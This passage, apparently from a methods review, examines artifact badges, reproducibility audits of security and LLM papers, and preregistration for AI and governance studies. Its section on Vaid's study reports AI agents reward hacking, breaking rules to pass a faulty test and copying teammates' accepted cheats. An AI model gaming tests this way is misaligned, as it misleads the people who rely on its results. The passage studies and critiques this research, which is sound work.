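Baek and Pradel also found 20 errors in the papers or their artifacts. All of these papers had a "Reusable" badge, but none had a "Results Reproduced" badge, so nobody had officially confirmed their numbers. Looking for such errors is the most promising way to use language models in artifact evaluation to find overclaims, because a person can check whether a script contradicts a paper.

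### Insecure code in published artifacts

None of the badges covers security. Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran automatic scanners on 1,388 artifacts from the four top security conferences and got 132,431 warnings. They checked 250 by hand, five from each of the 50 most widespread types of warning. Of these, 138 were false alarms, 102 concerned unsafe code that outsiders apparently couldn't exploit in the way the artifact used it, and 10 were plausible risks for people who reuse the code.

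The abstract reports that 44.8% of the reviewed findings are "security-relevant", which is correct but covers both the 102 and the 10. Writing that nearly half of the warnings are vulnerabilities, or that the artifacts contain 132,431 vulnerabilities, would be an overclaim.

One of the 10 is a program that identifies which software version a remote machine is running, much as a scan for AI deployments does. It inserts the machine's address into a system command without checking the address first. This is harmless when researchers enter the addresses themselves, but if somebody offered the program as an online service, an attacker could enter a command in place of an address and take control of the server. People who rerun a published artifact should therefore use an isolated environment, even if the artifact has every badge.

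### Artifacts for governance studies

Nonprofits, security companies and government agencies publish many governance studies themselves, so no conference committee evaluates them. Machine learning conferences don't run artifact evaluation, according to D'Elia and colleagues. But anyone can publish an artifact, and the rules at conferences that do evaluate them count datasets and raw survey results as artifacts.

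| Study | What to publish | What others could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Dated captures of every page used; the codebook (written rules for assigning labels); each scorer's labels before discussion; companies' objections and the resulting changes; the script that adds up the scores | Whether the evidence supports each score, how often the scorers agreed, and whether other weights change the ranking |
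| Survey | The full questionnaire in its original order; who was invited and how many answered; anonymized answers; the weighting script | Every percentage and its denominator, and the effect of weighting or of dropping "do not know" answers |
| Scan | Search queries and detection rules; dates; the machines' saved replies; scripts that remove duplicates and decoys | The count, and how much it changes with a different cutoff |

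Scorers' first labels are easy to lose because a team needs only the final labels once it has settled its disagreements. Without the first labels, nobody can check the reported agreement between scorers or see which indicators they found ambiguous.

Baek and Pradel classify scripts by whether they copy stored results, recalculate the results from saved raw data, or repeat the whole experiment. Governance studies can rarely offer the third kind, since companies edit their websites, a new sample of respondents gives different answers, and a new scan finds different machines. D’Elia and colleagues call survey results unreproducible by design, but want authors to publish the raw data so that others can look for errors. Evaluators can usually do no more than recalculate the results, and only if the authors saved the raw material. For a scorecard or a survey, the recalculated numbers should match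 the paper exactly, so evaluators wouldn't need to argue about how much difference to tolerate.

Some of this material is sensitive, such as a list of unprotected servers, and USENIX Security lets authors restrict access to it. Artifacts in permanent storage can also become unavailable. Zenodo removed one EuroSys artifact at its uploader's request.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) published a governance study of this kind, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, at USENIX Security. They examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of security flaws and found that 36% had no channel for receiving them. They put their list of vendors on Zenodo and printed their codebook in an appendix. They traced changes in the policies over time using archived versions. Two researchers independently labeled 100 of the 422 policy excerpts about AI, with a kappa of 0.816, and one of them labeled the rest.

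secartifacts' *Results*, the conference's list of badges, shows only the "Available" badge for this study. *The State of Passkeys*, a study of how websites have adopted a replacement for passwords, has all three, so measurement studies can earn the "Results Reproduced" badge too.

But that badge wouldn't show whether the categories are named accurately. Piao and colleagues classify 103 vendors (39%) as "restrictive", which they define as either rejecting reports about AI or lacking a channel for reports. Since 96 of the 264 vendors have no channel, this implies that only about seven of the 103 actually reject AI reports. A journalist could easily write that 39% of AI vendors reject reports of flaws in their AI, when most of these vendors have never set up a way to report any flaw. Evaluators who repeated the count would also get 103 and have no reason to object.

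## What have reproducibility audits found?

In a reproducibility audit, researchers try to get the same results as a set of published papers. Audits of security research have found that most papers come without code, and that most of the available code still doesn't run after an hour's work. They provide much weaker evidence on whether artifact evaluation helps, mainly because authors choose whether to take part.

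Unlike artifact evaluators, auditors also cover papers whose authors never submitted anything for evaluation, often years after publication.

In an indirect audit, researchers check whether a study provides materials such as code, data and a description of the method detailed enough for others to repeat it. In a direct audit, they run the code and compare its output with the paper. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers doing an indirect audit would check whether the team had published every company's score on every indicator, and those doing a direct audit would recalculate the average from those scores.

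### Machine learning papers at the top security conferences

In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues examined 744 machine learning papers from the four top security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They chose machine learning because it needs less special equipment than fields such as wireless network research. If a paper had no link to its code, they searched the web and the authors' sites. The work took about eight person-years.

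For the direct audit, the auditors followed the original authors' instructions and spent at most an hour fixing problems. If they had to train a model first, they stopped after ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published one.

| Stage | Papers | Share of all 744 |
|---|---|---|
| Code available | 298 | 40% |
| Code ran | About 131 (44% of those with code) | 18% |
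| Code gave the stated result | 59 (20% of those with code) | 8% |

Most of the other 92% of papers had no code to test, so the audit didn't show that they were wrong. Only 11 papers had code that ran and gave different results, and some of those differences may come from the ten-hour limit on training. The remaining programs ran but lacked something the auditors needed for a comparison. For example, one paper claims that its system is faster than others, but its code only prints "DONE!".

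A more patient team could probably have made more of the code run. But the auditors recorded the most favorable outcome for each paper and didn't check whether the code was correct, so a buggy program that reproduced the published number would count as a success.

### Eleven years of applied security research

*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) did a similar audit of 2,009 papers on all security topics, published between 2013 and 2023 at four smaller conferences (ACSAC, WiSec, AsiaCCS and EuroS&P). It kept the one-hour limit but counted results as reproduced if they came within 10% of the published ones. Both audits cite the same earlier study as the model for their tolerance, and neither explains why it chose 5% or 10%.

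The abstract reports that 10% of papers provide runnable artifacts and 3.9% produce a reproducible one. The 3.9% refers to 78 papers whose authors designed the artifact to regenerate their results and whose code ran. The auditors don't report how many of the 78 came within 10% of the published results, so 3.9% is the most that could have passed their test.

That is less than the 8% from the 2023 audit, but it isn't good evidence that the smaller conferences do worse. Machine learning code usually prints the accuracy figure the paper reports, whereas a paper about a new network protocol needs a separate script to measure the protocol's speed. Among machine learning papers, the two audits found similar shares of working artifacts, 39% in 2025 and 44% in 2023.

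The 2025 audit also gives five different counts of papers with artifacts:

| Where the count appears | Papers with artifacts |
|---|---|
| Abstract | 550 |
| Text | 579 |
| Text, adding up the four conferences | 508 |
| Chart of availability | 548, plus 2 on request |
| Chart of attempts to run the code | 489 |

The paper doesn't explain the differences. The abstract's 550 matches the availability chart if the two artifacts available on request are included. The auditors found 56 dead links, which may account for part of the gap between 579 and the lower counts.

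The discrepancy slightly changes the headline figure but not the conclusion. In the second chart, 177 artifacts ran, or 8.8% of all papers. The 10% in the abstract seems to come from applying the 35% success rate to the highest count, 579, although 177 is 35% of 508.

The audit's 10% figure for runnable code is also an average over eleven years of improvement. The share of papers with code rose from about 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023, and the share with code that ran rose from under 1% to 21%. Citing the audit to show that 10% of security research now provides runnable code understates the 2023 rate by about half.

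Many of the failures had simple causes, such as missing instructions, software packages that no longer existed, or file paths that had to be edited throughout the code. Nearly half of the artifacts with complete instructions ran, compared with 20% of those with an empty instruction file.

### How long does a badge stay accurate?

Badges are fairly reliable at first. In the 2023 audit, Olszewski and colleagues followed the authors' instructions for 19 artifacts that USENIX Security had evaluated in 2022, and agreed with the badges for 15. The disagreements were usually due to a software package that no longer installed properly or data that only the evaluators had been allowed to see.

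Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tested whether another researcher could get the code running for 97 artifacts that had already earned the highest badge at two security conferences, ACSAC and PETS. This test falls half-way between checking the research and building on it. The artifacts came from 2020 and from a recent year. According to Ballon (2026), in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, an article from the researchers' institute, the researchers didn't contact the original authors, but they could search the web and ask AI systems for help, and they generally stopped after an hour.

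| Outcome | Artifacts |
|---|---|
| Missing, or lacking essential parts | 12 |
| Needed hardware or software that isn't widely available | 23 |
| Didn't run within an hour | 19 |
| Ran, with ten minutes or more of active work | 20 |
| Ran, with less than ten minutes of active work | 23 |

The study found that only 43 of the 97 artifacts (44%) were reusable, but the 23 with special requirements might work on the right machine. Of the 62 artifacts the team could fairly test, 69% ran. The study doesn't show that the badges were wrong, because a program that worked in 2020 can stop working without anybody changing it. Three artifacts that had worked during evaluation were unusable four months later.

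Nor did the team check whether the 43 working artifacts still gave the published results, so "44% reproducible" would be an overclaim.

Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue in *Living Artifacts* that conferences now validate individual claims without creating software that other teams can build on. As a solution, they propose "living artifacts", whose published version would stay frozen while other researchers update copies of it on shared computing infrastructure. Each new version would link to the original and credit its authors.

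Studies that measure AI deployment could use both an archived version of their code and a maintained one. Checking Censys' count of Ollama servers from September 2025 requires the original detection rules and the servers' saved replies, while a new count requires rules that recognize today's version of Ollama. But maintenance takes time and money, and by the time the code needs updating, the students who wrote it have often left and the grant has run out.

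### When the model changes or disappears

Researchers can often install an old version of a program, but not a commercial language model that its developer has withdrawn. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) looked at 85 language model papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 had artifacts that looked complete. The team could get only five of the 18 to run. They repeated these experiments up to 30 times each, or until they had spent $500. Two of the five studies were partly reproducible, and three weren't reproducible.

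In one of the three, the original paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. The average in 15 new runs was between about 46% and 55%. The original paper didn't specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so the team had to pick one. The results don't show whether the version explains the gap or the original number was too high.

Most of the 69 papers failed for ordinary reasons, such as missing code. Withdrawn models affected at least four of the 18 papers with promising artifacts. The sample was more favorable than usual because the team included papers from the second conference only if they had a badge.

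In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reimplemented a published method for detecting hate speech that had been described only as using GPT-4, and tried three versions of the model. Accuracy ranged from 77% to 89%, and the share of hateful posts caught ranged from 41% to 82%. An auditor who did everything else right could miss even the 10% tolerance by picking the wrong version.

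Papers often don't specify exactly which model they studied. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 and couldn't identify the exact model in 53 of them. None of the 53 mentioned this as a limitation. The Frontier Lag audit found a similar lack of detail about whether a model's reasoning mode was on.

Badges don't solve the problem either. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, did an indirect audit of 640 papers, of which 63 had badges. Their published counts for 2025 allow a comparison:

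| Fault, papers from 2025 | With a badge (34 papers) | Without a badge (135 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, incomplete or unusable code | 21% | 34% |
| Missing version information | 50% | 39% |

Badged papers did better on code but worse on version numbers, possibly because an artifact with more files gives an auditor more places to find a missing version number. The numbers are small, and the researchers describe the badge results as associations.

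Angermeir and colleagues conclude that badges aren't a reliable indicator of reproducibility, since about half of the artifacts with a "Reusable" badge failed ACM's requirements a year later. They give the total as 16, but their counts for the two conferences add up to 15. Most of the artifacts hadn't changed since 2024, so either the evaluators had overlooked the faults or something outside the artifact had changed, such as a package or a model. The audit can't show which.

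A commercial model used to label documents can be withdrawn after a study is finished. If researchers record its exact version and save every answer, others can still recalculate the study's totals, but they can't check whether the model would give the same answers again. An open-weight model reduces this problem because researchers can archive the model too.

### Faults that a rerun doesn't reveal

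Rerunning a study exactly also repeats any mistakes in its design. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2020) checked 30 papers from the top security conferences for ten such mistakes and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data didn't fully represent the real problem. In 73%, the researchers had trained the system with information it wouldn't have in practice, such as data from the future. The 30 papers were chosen to cover many topics, so these percentages are a rough guide to the field in the 2010s.

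One example is software that detects malicious Android apps. Researchers often collect apps from several stores, and most of the harmless apps come from Google Play while most of the malicious ones come from Chinese stores. Arp and colleagues reran a well-known detector on data like this, and it caught 96% of the malicious apps. When they took both kinds of app from Google Play, it caught 85%. One of the five features the detector relied on most to recognize a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so it had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

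Anyone who reran the first experiment would get 96% again and could award it a reproducibility badge. To find the mistake, they would have to check where the apps came from.

*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) audits studies in which language models confirm that known security flaws are real, usually by running a test program that reports success or failure. Chen ran such programs on software whose developers had already fixed the flaw. In 20 of 30 checks, the program still reported success, so its report wasn't evidence of the flaw. All 30 checks come from one benchmark, and Chen calls the results exploratory, so the two-thirds rate may not hold elsewhere.

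Researchers who scan the internet for AI deployments can do a similar check by running their detection rule on machines they know don't run a language model and counting the matches. Hou and colleagues' rule would have wrongly matched any ordinary Jupyter notebook server.

### Do evaluation committees improve artifacts?

Mirkovic and Balenson write that artifact evaluation has made artifacts better and more available. This is plausible, but the audits support it only weakly.

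In the 2023 audit, Olszewski and colleagues compared the share of papers with code before 2020 with the share from 2020 on, because USENIX Security introduced its committee that year. The share rose, but they found no significant difference (p = 0.068), since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. They concluded that committees "have yet to achieve their intended goals".

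The test can't support that conclusion. It pools four conferences, three of which had no committee during the audit period, so averaging could have hidden a large effect at USENIX Security. A non-significant result also doesn't show that there is no effect.

According to the audit's abstract, evaluated artifacts also work at a higher rate than others. The body of the paper calls this observation anecdotal because the auditors had too few artifacts for a statistical test. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) misstates the audit's other finding. It reports that committees brought no significant improvement in "availability or functionality", but the auditors tested only availability.

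Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) have far more data on availability. For *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, they built a tool that finds links to artifacts in papers and ran it on close to 9,000 papers published at the four top conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily throughout, and recent changes in conference policy didn't consistently coincide with further increases. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore tend to credit a new policy with a trend that was already under way.

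The policies did coincide with a clear move to more stable hosting services. If the policies caused the move, that is a benefit, since over half of the 56 dead links in the 2025 audit belonged to artifacts from the previous four years.

The 2025 audit provides the most direct comparison of artifacts with and without evaluation. At ACSAC and WiSec, the two conferences in it with committees, the chance that an artifact ran rose with its badge:

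| Artifacts from ACSAC and WiSec, 2017–2023 | Share that ran |
|---|---|
| Not submitted for evaluation | 15% |
| "Available" badge | 21% |
| "Functional" badge | 53% |
| "Results Reproduced" badge | 64% |

A badge from an evaluation committee is a useful sign that a paper's code will run, but it doesn't show that the committee improved the code, because authors choose whether to submit. Suppose 100 papers have code, and 40 of the programs work. Authors submit 50 programs for evaluation, including 35 of the 40 that work, and the committee changes nothing. An auditor would still find that 70% of the evaluated programs work, compared with 10% of the others.

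At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts were an estimated 7 to 54 percentage points more likely to run than others. At WiSec, the estimate ranged from 18 points less likely to 27 points more likely. Olszewski and colleagues conclude that ACSAC's committee improves artifacts, but that WiSec's doesn't measurably improve them. They attribute the difference to ACSAC's procedure, in which evaluators and authors spend a month exchanging questions and fixes, whereas WiSec's evaluators tested what they received and reported the result.

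Their explanation makes sense, and conferences lose little by copying ACSAC. But the midpoints of the two intervals differ by 26 points with a margin of error of about 33, so the committees might be equally effective. WiSec also specializes in wireless security, and 28% of its artifacts needed hardware or licenses that the auditors lacked, compared with 10% at ACSAC. Participation differed too: authors submitted 79% of artifacts at ACSAC and 58% at WiSec. (The "90%" in the audit's abstract refers only to ACSAC's last two years.)

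Authors' choice of whether to apply for a badge also affects comparisons between fields. According to *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025), 11.9% of language model studies had a "Reusable" badge, compared with 29.1% of other studies. Language model researchers may have applied less often or failed more often, but badge counts can't show which.

*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) suggests that artifact evaluation may have had limited observed benefits partly because submission is voluntary. Requiring everyone to take part would remove this self-selection, but conferences have only partly done so. USENIX requires artifact sharing, but checking whether the artifacts work is optional.

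Evaluators see each artifact when it arrives and again after the authors have fixed it, so conferences already have the records to count how many failed at first and worked at the end. Publishing that count would show how many artifacts the process repaired, regardless of which authors volunteered. It would miss code that authors cleaned up before submitting because they expected a check. To measure that effect, a conference could invite a random half of its authors to take part and later audit the papers of both halves.

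## What does preregistration prevent?

Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to present a result they found by searching as one they predicted. They publish a dated plan of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect or examine the data, so readers can compare the finished paper with the plan. Artifact evaluators can't make this comparison because they see only the analysis the researchers kept. A preregistered study can still overclaim, for example by generalizing from one model to AI in general.

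### How searching produces false positives

Economists who survey 1,000 firms to find out whether AI raises profits could end up with a publishable effect even if AI makes no difference to those firms.

Researchers might measure profit, revenue, hiring and staff turnover, find a difference only in turnover, and leave the other three out of the paper. This is selective reporting, and it can also hide entire studies. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, but only 48% of those with negative results. If half of 100 trials had positive results and half had negative results, doctors could read roughly 49 positive trials and 24 negative ones, and would conclude that the drugs had worked in two-thirds of trials.

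The economists might also notice that AI users in retail did better than other retailers and then write an introduction arguing that AI should help retailers most. Psychologists call this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". It is misleading because researchers can't test an idea on the same data that suggested it.

Even with a fixed hypothesis, the economists have many defensible choices, which methodologists call researcher degrees of freedom. They can drop firms that answered "do not know" or count them as non-users. They can weight firms equally or by employment, compare profits with the last quarter or the last year, and exclude the top 1%, the top 5%, or none of the firms as outliers. These choices allow 24 analyses of one dataset. Even economists who run only one analysis can go wrong if they choose it after looking at the data, because different data might have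 led them to a different choice.

Researchers usually set the threshold for significance at 5%, so if AI has no effect, a single test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive in *n* independent tests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

If there is no real effect, 24 independent tests at the 5% level have a 71% chance of producing at least one false positive. The economists' 24 analyses use the same firms, so they aren't independent and the true chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. If the economists had registered one analysis in advance, they could still have run the other 23, but readers would know which one was the planned test.

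### The evidence from psychology

Psychologists turned to preregistration after many of their findings failed to replicate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published its attempt to repeat 100 studies from three prestigious psychology journals. Although 97% of the original studies had reported a significant effect, only 36% of the replications did, and the replication effects were about half as large on average. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, attributes such failures largely to researcher degrees of freedom.

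The project doesn't show that 64% of the original findings were false, since a replication can miss a real effect. It also doesn't show how much of the gap preregistration would have closed. If journals mostly reject studies without a significant result, nearly all published studies will have one, even if every researcher followed a preregistered plan.

Other researchers have compared preregistered studies with ordinary ones. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found fewer positive results and much smaller effects in preregistered studies. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed 515 studies that link brain measurements to psychological traits and also found fewer positive results in the 26 that mentioned a preregistration. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, summarize two more comparisons,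 by Scheel and colleagues and by Toth and colleagues, and add their own.

| Comparison | What counted as one result | Positive, preregistered | Positive, not preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | A paper's first hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Every formally stated hypothesis | 48% | 61% or 66% (van den Akker and colleagues give both) |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | A paper's key finding | 64% | 79% |
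| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | A study with at least one significant link | 81% | 97% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Every hypothesis test they could identify | 69% | 68% |

The last and most careful comparison, by Van den Akker and colleagues, matched each of 193 preregistered studies with a non-preregistered study on a similar topic from the same year. The preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 participants, compared with 116), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often results were positive or in how large effects were. Vaccaro cites this paper among the evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, although it found neither.

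One possible reason for the disagreement is that Scheel and colleagues looked only at registered reports, while van den Akker and colleagues excluded them. Registered reports are a stricter format in which a journal accepts a paper before the results exist, so the benefit may come mainly from the journal's promise to publish. Schäfer and Schwarz found similar effect sizes in registered reports and in other preregistered studies, which is some evidence against this explanation, but they had only 16 registered reports.

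None of these comparisons proves that preregistration causes the difference, because researchers decide whether to preregister. As with artifact badges, more careful researchers may be more likely to volunteer. Researchers may also preregister some kinds of study more often than others. For example, all three replications in the brain review were preregistered, and researchers often replicate a finding because it looks doubtful. Van den Akker and colleagues found no convincing evidence that preregistration prevents the practices it targets.

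According to *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026), parapsychologists used an early form of registered reports long before other psychologists did, and these papers contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles in the field. Most scientists think there are no psychic effects to find, so the format probably reduced false positives. But the parapsychologists who chose it may also have been more careful.

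### Registered reports and the fuzzing workshop

Journals review a registered report in two stages. In the first, reviewers assess the research question, methods and analysis plan before any data exist. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the finished paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. In the second stage, reviewers check that they did. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and *Practical routes to preregistration* counts over 300 journals that have adopted it. The promise removes most of the authors' incentive to search for a significant result and prevents the journal from rejecting a paper because its results are negative.

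Security researchers have tried the format in fuzzing, which means testing a program with huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks. In *Journal Special Issue on Fuzzing*, Cadar, Böhme and colleagues proposed preregistration because they considered the incentives in their field "broken". They explain in the Internet Society's *Proceedings of FUZZING 2022* (2022) that reviewers at the first workshop judged whether an idea was important and the planned evaluation sound, and explicitly ignored how strong any preliminary results were. The organizers hoped to "minimize the temptation to overclaim". They accepted seven of nine drafts, and the researchers could then run their experiments and submit the full paper to a software engineering journal, where reviewers and an artifact evaluation committee would check that they had followed the plan.

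One of the seven, *DatAFLow* (Herrera, Payer and Hosking, 2023), presents a fuzzer that tracks how data move through a program, whereas most fuzzers track which parts of the code run. The established fuzzers generally did better, because tracking data made each run take about ten times as much computation. The paper reports this in its abstract, along with the finding that the new fuzzer caught some bugs the others missed. A paper about a new tool that mostly does worse than existing ones is much harder to publish under ordinary reviewing than in this format.

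Seven drafts with no comparison group can't show that the format reduces overclaiming, but it seems practical, because the workshop was still using it in its fifth edition. NDSS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 lets authors change their plan if they justify every change in a summary that reviewers check.

Massacci (2026), in *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, wants to replace the standard paper at software engineering conferences with a reviewed proposal, followed a year later by shorter reports of the results. Anyone could submit a results report, so researchers with no stake in an idea could test it, if they were willing to spend a year on someone else's idea.

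### Preregistering experiments with AI agents

Vaccaro argues that experiments with AI agents need preregistration even more than experiments with people. In experiments with AI agents, researchers give a language model a task, a game or a moral dilemma and record what it does. A new version takes seconds and costs cents, so a researcher can try hundreds of versions and publish one.

Vaccaro lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust until they get the result they want. They cover the model and its settings, its tools and memory, the prompt, the tasks and number of runs, the treatment of refusals and malformed answers, the statistical analysis, and what goes into the paper. Some are easy to overlook, such as letting the model reason for longer in one condition than in another.

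To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. For example, people asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometers will probably guess a greater length than people asked whether it is longer than 500. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions of the experiment. On the scale Vaccaro used, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from negative values, where the model moved away from the anchor, to values above 1.

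A researcher could therefore have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse, and could have picked three models that agreed and called the finding robust. But the range exaggerates how much honest studies would differ, because each version covers one model and one question, while a typical study would average over several. Some of the variation is also probably real, since models may differ in how prone they are to anchoring.

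Vaccaro's template for registering such experiments has six main parts. The last column, which isn't part of the template, gives a possible counterpart for governance studies.

| Part | What researchers commit to or disclose | Counterpart in a governance study |
|---|---|---|
| Models and prompts | Exact model version, settings, limits on retries, full text of every prompt | Search queries and detection rules, or the codebook, word for word |
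| Pilot history | How many prompts and models they tried, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses | Which companies' documents the scorers had already read |
| Planned and exploratory analyses | The main outcome, the statistical test, how to interpret it, and what happens to refusals; they label everything else exploratory | The main percentage, its denominator, and what happens to "do not know" answers |
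| Robustness checks | A full list of the variations, with results for all of them | Every cutoff for removing decoys |
| Staged designs | Rules for adjusting the experiment after a pilot, such as using harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90% | What to do if a company publishes a new policy halfway through |
| Transparency | What they will share and where, and a statement that data collection hasn't begun | Where saved pages and machines' replies will go |

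The pilot history is the most useful part of a preregistration because it makes it harder to run everything first, find the version that works, and register it as if it were new. A researcher can still lie about the earlier runs, but only by making a specific false statement that a colleague or a usage log could expose.

The economist John Horton and colleagues object that preregistration is hardly worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who doubts the result can rerun it with other prompts. Vaccaro replies that the low cost also makes it easy to search for a favorable result, and that reviewers rarely have time to try the alternatives. Vaccaro has the better argument for papers that few people will check. For a famous result, cheap reruns by critics may be more effective than a preregistered plan, because critics can test versions that the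 original researchers never considered.

Published code lets others reproduce the final experiment, but it doesn't include the prompts the researchers tried and dropped.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) shows what a registered plan does for a result that is easy to misreport in either direction. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

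The researchers registered the trial on AsPredicted, a public registry, before the participants began. They registered the detailed statistical plan after the trial had started, but before they learned which participants had used AI. The trial found no benefit from AI on its primary outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

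The secondary outcomes were success rates on four individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025).

Without the registered plan, a paper could have made this last comparison its main finding, perhaps with the headline "AI makes novices 28% more likely to succeed in the lab". If AI makes no difference and the tests are independent, testing four tasks gives about a 19% chance of at least one false positive, and testing a second group of participants raises it further. The researchers didn't correct for this, arguing that each task measures a different skill, but readers can allow for it because they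 know which outcome the plan put first.

Hong and colleagues put the primary result first in their abstract and label a pooled estimate as post hoc, meaning they planned it after seeing the data. That estimate suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But in their discussion they write that AI access "did improve cell culture performance", which is stronger than the main analysis of that task supports.

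Reporting that AI doesn't help novices would be an overclaim too. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but only nine people across both groups did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result also applies to models from mid-2025, not current ones.

The researchers disclosed two changes to their original plan. They replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers. They also lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of the original, because they could give participants only small amounts of material. They made both changes before they knew who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen them to favor either group.

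### Cheating among AI agents

A study can also be called "preregistered" when nobody outside the project can see its plan yet. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents copy cheating from each other. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

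Before each experiment, Vaid saved a written protocol in the project's repository. It fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons, analysis code and a predicted range for each result. Any later amendments have a date and a reason. The protocols are more detailed than many public registrations, but Vaid plans to release them only with the published article, and the November 2026 version is a preprint. For now, readers have to trust that the protocols existed and haven't changed, because the owner of a private repository controls its contents. A copy in a public registry, closed to readers until publication, would have solved this problem.

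The plans also don't cover everything in the paper. Vaid pooled ten comparisons and estimated that seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119. Vaid planned this analysis after running the experiments, though before fitting the pooled model, so it would be wrong to report the 119 as a preregistered result. Vaid states that the confirmatory tests are the ones within each experiment.

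Preregistration did not limit the scope of the claims. The abstract describes six frontier models and 20,111 agents, but 16,129 (80%) were instances of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The only Anthropic model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts. The total also counts agents once per round, so 2,700 agents in two of the experiments account for 10,391 of the 20,111. Even if the experiments followed their protocols perfectly, the claim "AI agents copy cheating" would still be too broad.

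### Can governance studies be preregistered?

The most serious difficulty is that much of the evidence is already public. People who build a scorecard of AI companies have usually read the companies' policies, so they can choose, perhaps without noticing, indicators on which they know a company will do badly. A plan written after reading the policies isn't a prediction. *Registered reports in forensic science* explains that researchers can register a study of existing data if they write the plan before looking at the data, but few AI policy experts could honestly say they haven't looked.

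Scorers can reduce the problem by uploading the codebook to a public registry before they score anything, so that later changes are visible. They can test the codebook on documents with the company names removed, and leave these documents out of the results. A scorecard that covers only nine companies can't leave any of them out, but its scorers could test on documents from other companies or on outdated policies. They can also state which documents they had already read. Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered Frontier Lag, their audit of published papers, which shows that a study of existing documents can be preregistered.

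Surveys and internet scans are easier to preregister because researchers collect new data. A company that counts exposed AI servers could register its detection rule and its cutoff for decoys before it scans. Such a study may have no hypothesis, but Vaccaro points out that researchers can register how they will calculate an estimate, just as they can register a significance test.

Companies also release models, rewrite policies and delete pages during a study. Researchers can deal with this by fixing a date after which they ignore new documents, or by defining what they study broadly enough to include changes. Hong and colleagues took the second approach, giving participants all the frontier models from three companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out during the trial. The drawback is that their result doesn't describe any particular model.

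Vague plans are a more common weakness, because researchers can follow one and still choose their result. Suppose the plan for a new edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index had been to "test whether transparency has declined". The researchers could then compare all the companies or only the nine in both editions, using all 100 indicators or only the nine that stayed the same. A useful plan would specify one of these four comparisons.

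Researchers will still have good reasons to depart from a precise plan, so they should keep a deviation log. It should record what changed, when and why, whether they had already seen the results, and what the original plan would have shown. Van den Akker and colleagues, for example, excluded some hypotheses they had planned to include in their own study, explained why, and reported that the result was practically the same either way.

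Labeling a finding exploratory lets researchers report patterns their plan did not anticipate. For example, if scorers notice halfway through that companies disclose less about military contracts than about any other topic, they can report this with the label and test it in the next edition.

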